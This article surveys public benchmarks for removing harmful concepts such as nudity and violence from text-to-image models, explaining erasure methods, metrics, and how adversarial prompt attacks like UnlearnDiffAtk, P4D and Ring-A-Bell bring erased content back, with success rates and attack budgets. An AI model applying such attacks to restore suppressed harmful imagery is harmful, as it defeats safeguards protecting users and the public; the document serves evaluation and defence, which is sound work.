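# Public benchmarks for unlearning harmful concepts in text-to-image models: what their design makes them measure

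## What is concept unlearning, and what does a benchmark of it have to measure?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Concept unlearning changes such a model, or steers it as it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen kind of image, such as nudity, violence or the style of a particular painter. Many papers call this concept erasure. The original model, which in most of this research is Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, is called the base model, and the result is called the unlearned model. Public benchmarks rank unlearning methods by how often the unlearned model still produces the concept and how well it still produces other images.

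Early researchers required only that a model not draw the concept when the prompt names it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* that a model can pass this test and still draw the concept for other prompts. They define unlearning as minimizing the probability, over all prompts, that the model generates an image containing the concept, while keeping unrelated images as good as before. They also assume a detector that is always right about whether the concept is present. A benchmark has a finite list of prompts and a detector that can make mistakes, so its scores only estimate how well a model meets this definition.

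### From noise to image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps until a picture remains. At each step, the network estimates which part of the current noisy image is noise, and the program subtracts a little of that estimate before running the network again. The process takes many steps because estimating all the noise at once is extremely hard (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022, *Safe Latent Diffusion*). The model removes noise from a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

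The prompt enters through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Inside the network, cross-attention layers match regions of the half-finished image with tokens and pass information from the text to the regions it concerns. To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program also estimates the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

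noise estimate used = ε(z) + α · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the current noisy latent, c the prompt, ε the network's estimate, and α a number above 1. The term in square brackets is the direction in which the prompt moves the image. Several unlearning methods use the same term with the sign reversed.

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, which is initialized with a number called the seed. The sample code in the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, a newer image model, sets the seed to 42 and the number of steps to 50. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the program will normally produce the same picture. A new seed gives another picture for the same prompt, with a different composition and sometimes different content.

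A prompt usually produces a harmful image for some seeds but not others. If a researcher uses the same seed to compare the base model and the unlearned model on one prompt, both start from the same noise, so the noise can't have caused any difference between their images. However, this comparison covers only one of very many possible draws.

### Why change the model itself?

Stable Diffusion learned from 2.32 billion images with English captions scraped from the web. The dataset's compilers labelled images that were likely to be inappropriate but left them in, and the model's developers kept them too. Schramowski and colleagues tested the effect with prompts made of a country adjective and the word "body". Across 50 countries, an automatic classifier found explicit nudity in 35% of the generated images on average, although no prompt asked for it.

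Cleaning the training data and training the model again takes a lot of computation and does not fully solve the problem. According to *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2025), training one version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 high-end chips, or more than three weeks of continuous running. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data without the images that a filter had marked as explicit. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran it on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues had drawn from real users' prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

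Filtering the finished image takes far fewer resources. The first Stable Diffusion release included a filter that returned a black picture when it detected explicit content. But anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers set during training) also controls the program that runs them and can switch the filter off.

Companies that publish model weights face this problem in practice. Black Forest Labs notes in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it cannot withdraw all copies of a model once it is out. It therefore fine-tuned its FLUX.2 models to suppress certain concepts before releasing them, in addition to filtering the training data and supplying output filters. It reports 77–98% fewer vulnerabilities than in earlier checkpoints, based on tests it commissioned from an outside firm, in which human labellers judged the images. Those tests did not measure what happens when users retrain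 the model.

### Three families of methods

Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, sort twelve published methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention at generation time.

Fine-tuning means training the model a little further. The standard example is ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs no images, only the name of the concept. One copy of the model stays frozen and serves as the teacher. The frozen copy estimates the noise with the concept's name as the prompt and again with no prompt, and the difference between the two shows which way the concept pulls. Training then adjusts the other copy until its estimate for the concept, ε′, points the opposite way:

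ε′(z, c) = ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

η sets the strength of the erasure, and a thousand small updates are enough. The result depends on which layers the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes a painter's style when the prompt names the painter and leaves other styles largely unchanged. For nudity, the same researchers changed the remaining layers instead (ESD-u), because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. ESD-u reduced the number of nude images on I2P from 796 to 134.

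Closed-form editing calculates the new weights directly, with no training loop. In Unified Concept Editing (UCE), Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, alter only the matrices through which text enters the cross-attention layers. They look for a new matrix W, in place of the old W₀, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W c − v‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

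The first sum runs over the concepts c to edit, and v is the output that each should now give. For nudity, v is the old matrix's output for an empty prompt, so the model treats the word "nudity" roughly like an empty prompt. The second sum runs over the concepts p to preserve. An exact formula gives the best W, and the edit takes less than a minute.

Steering a model at generation time leaves its weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third noise estimate at each step, conditioned on a text that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity, and steers the image away from that content. SLD changes only the parts of the latent where the prompt is moving the image towards the unwanted content, and it starts after a few steps to preserve the overall composition.

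*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) works mainly on the prompt. It represents the unwanted concept as a subspace, a set of directions in the space of text embeddings. It leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the rest lies from that subspace. If the distance without a token is clearly greater than average, SAFREE treats that token as a trigger and removes the part of its embedding that points along the unwanted directions.

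A user who holds the weights can run the model without SLD or SAFREE, just as they can run it without a filter. Gandikota and colleagues made this argument for ESD in 2023 and also claimed that users could not circumvent erasure in the weights. Later attacks have tested that claim. Leaderboards such as the one by Mansi and colleagues still list all three families together, and a developer cannot tell from a good rank there whether the protection would survive an open release.

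Almost all of this work concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its close relatives. Newer models such as Flux use flow matching, where the network predicts a direction of change (a velocity) instead of noise. Unlearning methods exist for these models too, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one that adapts ESD's training objective. But the eval-unlearn library still tests nearly every method on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

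### The measuring chain

Benchmarks differ in their parts, but a test generally runs like this:

1. The designers choose a concept and collect prompts that should bring it out. They fix a seed and the other settings for each prompt.
2. In some tests an attack then alters the prompts.
3. The unlearned model generates the images.
4. A detector decides for each image whether it shows the concept. This may be a classifier, such as NudeNet for nudity or Q16 for other harmful content, or a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. All of them make mistakes.
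5. The decisions give the attack success rate.
6. The model also generates images for harmless prompts, and one or more utility measures show how well it still handles them.
7. A rule turns the numbers into a rank.

The attack success rate (ASR) is a simple proportion:

ASR = (test prompts for which the detector finds the concept ÷ all test prompts) × 100%

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better for the unlearned model. The name is a little misleading, since researchers also report an ASR without any attack. The pre-attack ASR is measured on the original prompts, and the post-attack ASR is measured when an attack is allowed to change them.

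The term "post-attack" is used inconsistently. *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the attack UnlearnDiffAtk, counts only the additional successes as post-attack and adds them to the pre-attack figure to get the total. The leaderboard that uses this attack shows the total as the post-attack figure. The number of prompts also matters, because each one moves the ASR by 0.7 percentage points in the paper's 142-prompt nudity test.

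A white-box attack uses the model's weights, and a black-box attack does not. Both have a budget, which limits the text added, the optimisation steps, the images tried and the computing time. UnlearnDiffAtk is a white-box attack. For harmful concepts, it can add five tokens before the prompt and run up to 40 rounds of optimisation to find them, while the original prompt, the seed and the guidance scale (the α above) stay fixed. An ASR is hard to interpret without the attack's budget, because a low ASR may reflect a robust model or a short search.

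Utility covers everything the model was not meant to forget, and two measures of it appear in most papers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced, compares two sets of images. A network for recognising objects, Inception, turns every image into a list of features. For each set one computes the mean m of these features and their covariance C, which describes how they vary together. The distance is

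FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. Heusel and colleagues showed that the distance rises steadily as one blurs images or adds noise to them. In unlearning research one set usually comes from the unlearned model, with 30,000 captions from the photo collection COCO as prompts, and the other consists of real COCO photographs. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, also compute the distance to the base model's images, which shows more directly what unlearning has changed. FID looks at whole sets and pays no attention to whether a given picture fits its prompt.

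The CLIP score does measure that. CLIP is a pair of networks that place images and texts in one common space, so that a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, and higher is better. *CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by 2.5 to spread the scores out, but papers on unlearning use other scales. On COCO captions, base Stable Diffusion has a CLIP score of 0.1592 in the ESD paper and 31.32 in the UCE paper, though the two papers report nearly the same FID for it, 14.50 and 14.49. CLIP scores are therefore safe to compare only within one table.

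In an invented example, the concept is violence, the prompt is "an oil painting of a battlefield at dusk", and the seed is 1234. The base model generates wounded soldiers, so the prompt is a fair test. With the same prompt and seed, the unlearned model generates an empty field under a red sky. The detector gives this image a violence score of 0.1, below its threshold of 0.5, so the prompt does not count as a success in the pre-attack ASR. The attack then searches for a few tokens to add to the prompt. After some rounds, the unlearned model generates the soldiers again, the detector's score is 0.8, and the prompt counts as a success in the post-attack ASR.

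Suppose the benchmark has 200 such prompts, and the model generates violent images again for 30 of them without an attack and for 110 with one. The pre-attack ASR is 15% and the post-attack ASR is 55%. On harmless captions, FID has risen from 14.5 to 17 and the CLIP score has fallen from 31.3 to 30.9. Another method has a post-attack ASR of 40% and an FID of 25, so it is better on ASR and worse on FID. To rank the two methods, the benchmark needs a rule for how large an increase in FID is acceptable for a 15-point drop in ASR, and neither measurement provides that rule.

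### Two demands

Every benchmark has to weigh two demands: the concept must stay away, and the rest of the model must still work. Either is trivial to meet alone. A model that returns grey noise for every prompt has an ASR of zero, and the untouched base model has lost no utility at all. Real methods lie in between, and often a single setting moves them along. Gandikota and colleagues varied the strength η of ESD-u for nudity and tested each version on pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object:

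| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in classifier accuracy on object images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last few points of removal do far more damage to the model than the first 83. How much damage a benchmark finds depends on what it tests. Moon and colleagues test concepts close to the erased one, since a model that has unlearned Mickey Mouse may have lost Minnie Mouse as well. The weakest setting in the table, η = 1, has an FID of 13.68 on COCO captions, which is better than the base model's 14.50, perhaps because COCO contains no nudity. Judged by FID alone, the model would seem to have improved, even though it had become 7% worse at drawing ordinary objects.

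## Which public benchmarks exist, and how is each one built?

Public tests of concept unlearning come in three kinds. The simplest is a published dataset with scripts. Researchers download the prompts and code, run them on a model of their choice and report the results in their own papers. A live leaderboard is a web page where the maintainers collect results for many methods and can add new ones. A competition has entrants, rules and a deadline, and its organisers decide who has won. Some projects take more than one form, and their versions can differ because a paper's tables stay fixed while a leaderboard may gain methods or fall behind the paper.

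### From a prompt list to a leaderboard

I2P is the oldest of these tests. Schramowski and colleagues released it with SLD, in a paper that first appeared in 2022 and was presented at a computer-vision conference in 2023. They sorted its prompts into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. I2P is only a dataset, with no attack, table of results or way to submit a model, but it became the usual test for harmful content. Moon and colleagues compared six papers that introduced unlearning methods, and all six had used it.

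Researchers often run only part of I2P. For UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang, Jia and colleagues took 142 prompts for nudity, 756 for violence and 727 for illegal activity. They also added tasks unrelated to harm. They used 50 Van Gogh prompts for painting style, following the set-up of the ESD paper. They had GPT-4 write 50 prompts each for a church, a parachute, a garbage truck and a tench (a freshwater fish), and checked that the base model drew the object. They chose these four objects because they are easy to tell apart.

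NudeNet and Q16 classify the images generated from the harmful prompts. A classifier trained on 129 painting styles detects Van Gogh's style, and a standard object classifier identifies the objects. The attack may add five tokens to a harmful prompt but only three to a style or object prompt, because these prompts are shorter.

In 2024 the researchers, from Michigan State University and Intel, turned this test into a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and host small web applications. It was online by 17 June, when DamonDemon (2024), in *Update assets/nudity.csv*, revised its nudity results. The *UnlearnDiffAtk* board has six tasks: nudity, Van Gogh and the four objects. For each method it lists pre-attack ASR, post-attack ASR, FID and CLIP score, with no combined score. FID and CLIP score are measured on 10,000 captions from COCO. The rows run from the highest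 post-attack ASR to the lowest, so the least robust method comes first. Of the twelve methods on the board, eleven have a result for nudity and only six have one for the garbage truck.

Intel's *UnlearnDiffAtk-Benchmark*, which hosts the leaderboard on Hugging Face, was running in July 2025, and its file list showed that the newest results were about six months old. The folder also held result files for violence and illegal activity, unchanged for about a year. Of the three harmful concepts in the paper, the public page displays only nudity.

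### Styles and objects with known labels

The same Michigan State laboratory then built a benchmark with no harmful content. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose this design because the removal of harmful concepts is hard to score. I2P lists the concepts to remove, but it has no ground truth, meaning no correct labels and no objective line between a safe and an unsafe image. It is much easier to determine whether a picture shows a dog.

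They also found three gaps in earlier tests of styles and objects. Most papers tested a few hand-picked targets. Few measured what else the model had lost. Style classifiers also made many mistakes. One that recognised 85.4% of real paintings in the WikiArt collection recognised only 56.7% of the images from a Stable Diffusion 2.0 model fine-tuned on that collection.

UnlearnCanvas avoids the last problem by manufacturing its own styles. The researchers collected 400 photographs, 20 for each of 20 kinds of object, and a commercial photo-editing service rendered every photograph in 60 styles. This makes 24,000 pictures, each with a known object and a known style. A test then has four steps:

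1. The researchers fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pictures and train a classifier to recognise the styles and objects. The classifier identifies the style correctly in 98% of the fine-tuned model's images.
2. An unlearning method removes one style or one object from the fine-tuned model.
3. The unlearned model generates images for the removed concept and for the others.
4. The classifier labels the images.

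Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated for the removed concept that the classifier no longer assigns to it. It is roughly the reverse of an ASR, so higher is better. Retain accuracy is the share of images generated for other concepts that the classifier labels correctly. It is measured separately for concepts of the same kind as the target (in-domain) and of the other kind (cross-domain). If the target is the Van Gogh style, in-domain accuracy covers the other styles and cross-domain accuracy covers objects such as horses. The other four of the seven measures are FID, running time, memory and storage.

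To get these clean labels, the benchmark tests a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 400 renderings of the same photographs in each style, rather than the public model. A method that separates those styles well may do worse on concepts that the public model learned from millions of messy web images.

OPTML Group's *UnlearnCanvas* leaderboard listed five methods in August 2026, while the paper had tested nine. The paper also tested methods against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, on removing combinations such as dogs in the Van Gogh style, and on removing six styles one after another. The leaderboard has no columns for these tests and no overall score.

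*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) also uses objects as its concepts but changes how the concept enters the model. The objects are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of things such as airplanes. Five sentence templates and 30 seeds give 150 test cases per class on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first scenario uses only text, with both plain prompts and prompts altered by an attack called Ring-A-Bell.

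The other scenarios start from a picture of the object. One approach uses optimisation to turn the picture into a learned embedding that replaces a word in the prompt. The other runs the denoising process backwards, from the picture to the noise it could have come from, and the model starts from that noise. Weng and colleagues try each approach with access to the unlearned model (white-box) and with only an ordinary Stable Diffusion model as a substitute (black-box). Including the text scenario, there are five in total. They then use an object detector to calculate the Concept Reproduction Rate, which is an ASR under another name.

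This benchmark covers routes that a text-only test cannot, and these routes matter to anyone who offers image editing or personalised models. But it covers them only for airplanes and similar objects, not for any harmful concept.

### Larger sets of concepts and prompts

Moon and colleagues first released the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB) in 2024. It covers ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten items of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three concepts labelled NSFW ("not safe for work", a loose term for sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing content). They deliberately left out objects, arguing that a concept such as "car" is too general and that hardly anyone would want a model that cannot draw cars.

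Objects such as a church or a tench are convenient for testing whether a method can remove anything at all, and the detector rarely confuses them with something else. They are less useful for predicting how the method will perform on the concepts developers want gone. Artistic styles are also used as a stand-in for harmful content, but they are a target in their own right because artists and rights holders ask for their removal.

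HUB also uses far more prompts than most earlier tests of styles and objects, with 16,000 per concept. Those tests used between one and 50, often of the form "a photo of" followed by the concept's name. Moon and colleagues had a language model list attributes of each concept (for violence, these included war and murder) and then write prompts that combine up to three of them. This gave 10,000 prompts. Translating 1,000 of them into five languages added 5,000 more, and an attack produced the last 1,000.

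All tests run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fall under six perspectives:

- **Faithfulness:** how often the concept still appears, and how good the images look.
- **Alignment:** whether images still match their prompts. For a prompt that contains the removed concept, a vision-language model checks whether everything else in it is present.
- **Pinpoint-ness:** whether related concepts survive. For each target, the testers take the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places closest to it and generate ten images for each.
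- **Multilingual robustness:** how often the concept returns when the prompt is in Spanish, French, German, Italian or Portuguese.
- **Attack robustness:** how often it returns under Ring-A-Bell, which needs only a text encoder and not the unlearned model's weights.
- **Efficiency:** the time, memory and storage that unlearning takes.

Moon and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods by ranking them on nine measures and averaging each method's nine ranks. HUB is a dataset with scripts, so other researchers can repeat this calculation with their own method, but it has no submission process.

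Like *M-ErasureBench*, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) dates from December 2025, but it has far more concepts and far fewer prompts for each. It is designed to test whether a method removes a concept or only breaks the link to its name. Its 206 concepts are 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 company logos and I2P's seven harm classes. Each concept has one prompt with the plain name and ten that fuse the name with another word, as in "cutecat". The other prompts avoid the name and consist of up to ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones. A dog, for example, becomes a loyal companion with a wagging tail. People checked that these indirect prompts still bring the right concept to mind.

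*EMMA* tests conditions closer to ordinary use, where a person describes what they want. It involves no optimisation, so it has no attack in the sense that UnlearnDiffAtk does. The descriptions are informative only where the base model can draw the intended concept from them. Wei and colleagues found that the unmodified Stable Diffusion rarely draws the right celebrity from a description alone, so every unlearning method scores high on those descriptions by default.

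*EMMA* has 13 measures. Besides the five kinds of prompt, they cover whether random and similar concepts survive unlearning, FID, three kinds of computing resource use, and gender and ethnic bias. The bias measures compare images of "a person" with images of, for example, a man and a woman, to check whether unlearning has moved the neutral images closer to one group. Wei and colleagues published the code and prompts and reported every measure separately, without an overall rank.

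### A competition and a software library

The Genμ Challenge, the only competition in this group, was part of a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. According to its *About the Challenge*, entrants start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a supplied list of prompts and concepts. They may remove concepts one at a time in separate models, several at once in a single model, or several in sequence. The U&Me Workshop's *The Genμ Challenge @ U&Me 2025 Workshop* (2025) divides the test data into three sets: concepts to forget, unrelated concepts to keep, and close neighbours of the forgotten concepts. A model that has unlearned golden retrievers, for instance, should still draw other breeds of dog.

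Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Genμ*, call the score by which the challenge ranks its entries the Erasing-Retention-Robustness score, or ERR. It is the harmonic mean of five accuracies:

ERR = 5 ÷ (1/A_fgt + 1/A_ret + 1/A_adj + 1/A_ind + 1/A_adv)

A_fgt measures whether the model forgets the target concept under direct prompts, while A_ind and A_adv measure whether the concept stays forgotten under indirect and adversarial prompts. A_ret measures whether the model retains unrelated concepts, and A_adj measures whether it retains closely related ones. The five values are combined by harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of them is low, so an entry cannot win by doing very well on only four. If two entries tie, the one that changed the model's weights less ranks higher.

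Anyone could enter the Genμ Challenge, alone or in a team of up to five (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The original deadline was 1 August 2025, but in April 2026 the challenge's website still showed every stage as open, with the winners to be announced soon, so there was not yet a settled ranking.

The newest project, eval-unlearn, is a software library and a leaderboard. Mansi and colleagues (September 2026) argue that published scores are hard to compare because each paper uses its own data, measures and settings. Their library runs its twelve methods through the same pipeline, and other researchers can add a new method or measure without changing the core code. They say UnlearnCanvas and HUB both lack an interface for this.

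The library has nine measures. Four are attack success rates, one on plain I2P prompts and one each for the attacks Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and P4D. FID, CLIP score and TIFA measure image quality and how well the image matches the prompt. TIFA checks an image by asking a vision-language model questions about what the prompt called for. The last two are ERR, which comes from the Genμ Challenge, and UA-IRA, a retention score for user-supplied prompts.

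In July 2026 the *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* displayed seven of the nine, without P4D and ERR, and only for nudity. It ranks methods by a composite called BenchScore:

BenchScore(α) = α · S + (1 − α) · Q

S stands for safety and Q for quality. The board calculates the score once with α = 0.6 and once with α = 0.4, then ranks the methods by the average of the two, which gives S and Q equal weight.

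### The designs side by side

| Benchmark and kind | Base model | Concepts | Prompts | Attack | Utility measures | How ranks are formed | Who may submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (dataset) | SD 1.4 | 7 harm classes | 4,703 | None | Image quality, fit to prompt | No ranks | No submissions |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (leaderboard) | SD 1.4 | Nudity, Van Gogh, 4 objects | 142 for nudity, 50 for each other task | UnlearnDiffAtk, white-box | FID, CLIP score | Rows in order of post-attack ASR | Anyone; the maintainers run the test |
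| UnlearnCanvas (dataset and leaderboard) | SD 1.5, fine-tuned on the dataset | 60 styles, 20 objects | 1 per concept, by HUB's count | UnlearnDiffAtk, in the paper only | Two retain accuracies, FID | No overall rank | Anyone who shares a model |
| HUB (dataset) | SD 1.5 | 33, of which 3 NSFW | 16,000 per concept | Ring-A-Bell | FID, aesthetic score, fit to prompt, related concepts | Average of nine ranks | No submissions |
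| Genμ (competition) | SD 1.4 | Supplied list | Supplied list | Adversarial prompts | Unrelated and neighbouring concepts | Harmonic mean of five accuracies | Anyone, in teams of up to five |
| EMMA (dataset) | SD 1.4; 2.1 for one method | 206, of which 7 NSFW | Up to 31 per concept to test removal | None; indirect descriptions | Random and similar concepts, FID, bias | No overall rank | No submissions |
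| M-ErasureBench (dataset) | SD 1.4 | 10 objects | 150 per class | Ring-A-Bell, learned embeddings, inverted latents | Not part of the score | No overall rank | No submissions |
| eval-unlearn (library and leaderboard) | SD 1.4 for nearly all methods | Nudity on the board | Not stated on the board | Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D | FID, CLIP score, TIFA, UA-IRA | Average BenchScore | Anyone, by contributing code |

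SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

No two benchmarks in the table use the same combination of base model, concepts, prompts and attack, so a method's score on one can't be compared with its score on another. HUB and M-ErasureBench both use Ring-A-Bell, but their tests differ because HUB uses it to generate 1,000 prompts per concept and M-ErasureBench applies it to five short templates.

### How much harmful content do they cover?

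Harmful content is the usual justification for this research, but most of these benchmarks test little or none of it. It accounts for one of the six tasks on the UnlearnDiffAtk board, three of HUB's 33 concepts and seven of EMMA's 206. UnlearnCanvas and M-ErasureBench have none. The eval-unlearn board tests only harmful content, specifically nudity. *Join us for the Genμ Challenge on Generative Machine Unlearning* (Vatsa, 2025) gives an object, an identity and a style as examples of what entrants might remove.

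A wider table by Wei and colleagues, covering eleven benchmarks including their own, shows much the same pattern. Three benchmarks have no NSFW concepts, five have one to three, and three have seven or more. Nudity is the most common NSFW concept, and a dedicated detector can check for it by looking for particular body parts. Hate and harassment have no such concrete features to detect. In the table above, only I2P and EMMA cover all seven of I2P's classes.

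Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, found that papers variously label the removal of nudity as "explicit content", "unethical content", "inappropriate concepts" or "NSFW". HUB's NSFW category also includes violence. A method with a good "NSFW" score may therefore have been tested only on nudity, and the reader has to check the prompts to find out. Liu and colleagues also describe Six-CD, which has separate categories for "harm" and "nudity", but they criticise it for leaving out robustness and image quality.

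HUB's results suggest that success on styles, objects or celebrities may not predict success on harmful content. Of the seven methods it tested, the closed-form editor UCE was the best at removing celebrities, reducing the share of images that showed them from 62.8% to 0.1%, but the worst at removing NSFW content, which fell only from 64.7% to 60.3%. Moon and colleagues suspect that this is because so many different words are associated with NSFW content. A celebrity has one name to edit, while prompts can evoke violence with "war", "murder" and many other words. They also left NSFW content out of the test that checks whether images still reflect the rest of the prompt, because a harmful concept tends to affect the whole scene and is hard to separate from it.

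*Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is one exception to the thin coverage, with a toolkit and a study devoted to this kind of content. The eval-unlearn library, also called Eval-Learn, could also cover more than its board does. Its documentation states that its ASR measure works for every I2P category, although its version of ERR works only for nudity. Mansi and colleagues plan to extend the library beyond nudity and violence, and to newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

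## What does a score under a fixed attack budget tell us?

Benchmark designers decide in advance how much effort can go into attacking an unlearned model. UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, allows at most 40 rounds of optimisation per prompt.

### What the budget covers

The attack budget includes other limits besides the number of rounds. The table lists them, with the settings Zhang and colleagues chose for UnlearnDiffAtk on harmful concepts.

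| Limit | UnlearnDiffAtk on harmful concepts |
|---|---|
| Access | All weights of the unlearned model |
| Extra material | A target image that shows the concept |
| Added text | Five tokens, placed before the prompt |
| Search | 40 optimisation steps, one attack per prompt |
| Images the attacker may try | Apparently one per step |
| What must stay the same | Original prompt, seed and guidance scale |
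| Computing time | No set limit; 26.29 minutes per prompt on average |

The labels white-box and black-box describe an attacker's access only roughly, and it is clearer to name the components that the attacker may use. According to Eval-Learn's *asr mma diffusion*, MMA-Diffusion, one of the attacks in the eval-unlearn library, uses the text encoder's gradients, which show how a small change to the text would change its embedding. But Stable Diffusion 1.x takes its text encoder from CLIP, which anyone can download, and ESD and UCE leave the encoder unchanged. An attacker can therefore run the whole search without access to the unlearned model. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, list MMA-Diffusion with the black-box attacks in one place and with the attacks that have gradient access in another.

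### Why the score is a lower bound

Suppose a benchmark has n prompts, and A is the set of all texts that the budget allows the attacker to add. For prompt i and added text a, let yᵢ(a) be 1 if the detector finds the concept in the resulting image and 0 if it does not. The search settles on one text aᵢ for each prompt. Then

(1/n) Σ yᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σ max yᵢ(a)

where the maximum runs over all texts a in A. The left side is the measured ASR. The right side is the ASR of a perfect search, which finds a working text whenever one exists. A larger budget adds texts to A and removes none, so the right side can only rise or stay the same. The measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker with this budget, or with any larger one, would achieve.

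CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so five tokens can form roughly 3 × 10²³ different strings. UnlearnDiffAtk's search is guided, but in 40 steps it can test only a tiny fraction of these strings.

A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. If the detector is right, a single success proves that the model can still produce the concept for that prompt, while a failure shows only that this search found nothing. Mansi and colleagues make the same point and add that prompts that seemed safe in one search have repeatedly turned out to be unsafe in another. One remedy is to run several attacks and keep the worst result, which is how *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines attack resistance. This raises the lower bound on the model's vulnerability, but it remains a lower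 bound because nobody can run every possible attack.

The inequality applies to the detector's decisions. If the detector mistakes a bare shoulder for nudity, the measured ASR can be higher than the share of prompts that bring the concept back. A high ASR is strong evidence only if someone has checked a sample of the images counted as successes.

### How much does the optimisation add?

UnlearnDiffAtk searches for added tokens that help the unlearned model predict the noise in a noised picture of the forbidden concept. The picture specifies what to restore, so the attack does not need a second model for that.

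P4D (Prompting4Debugging), an earlier white-box attack, does need the base model. It loads that model next to the unlearned one and uses gradients from both, according to Eval-Learn's *ASR P4D*. The source of the target picture makes little difference to UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an ESD model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they reached an ASR of 76.05% for nudity with target pictures from version 1.4 and 73.94% with pictures from version 2.1.

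They also ran control experiments on the same ESD model and 142 nudity prompts. In the random-text control, the attacker puts random tokens in front of the prompt and has 40 tries, to match the 40 steps of the optimising attacks. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Attack on ESD | Prompts that brought nudity back | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 of 142 | 20.42% |
| Random added text | 82 of 142 | 57.75% |
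| P4D | 99 of 142 | 69.71% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 108 of 142 | 76.05% |

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds on 79 more prompts than the original texts do. Random text, which requires no gradients or access to the weights, succeeds on 53 more than the original texts, or two-thirds of that increase. Much of the attack's apparent power therefore comes from having many tries.

The 57.75% matters even to a company that offers an unlearned model only through a website. Such a company does not have to worry about attackers who hold the weights, so the post-attack ASR of 76.05% may not apply to it, but persistent users can still make many attempts. The UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard has columns for pre-attack and post-attack ASR but none for random text, so its readers cannot separate the effect of repeated tries from that of optimisation.

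UnlearnDiffAtk's advantage over P4D is also smaller than it appears from the table. It is six points for nudity, but on 756 violence prompts the two attacks score almost the same against ESD, with 80.82% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 80.56% for P4D. On 727 prompts for illegal activity, P4D is slightly ahead, with 85.83% against 85.01%.

### What many tries do to a small chance

Suppose each try brings the concept back with probability p, and the tries are independent. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

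1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), the chance of at least one success is 18% in ten tries, about 55% in 40 and 87% in 100, even though the model is the same. In the control experiment, 113 prompts did not bring nudity back without an attack. Random text succeeded on 53 of them, assuming its 82 successes include the 29 prompts that worked without an attack. If p were the same for all 113 prompts, a p of about 1.6% would be enough to produce this result.

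The formula applies only if one successful try is enough to count a prompt as broken. Zhang and colleagues do not state outright whether UnlearnDiffAtk counts a success at any of its 40 steps or only at the last. But they call the 40 steps a "query budget" and give the random attacks the same number, which suggests that the attack checks an image at every step and that any success counts. Benchmark designers should state this rule, because at p = 2% the ASR is 55% if any success counts and 2% if only the last step does.

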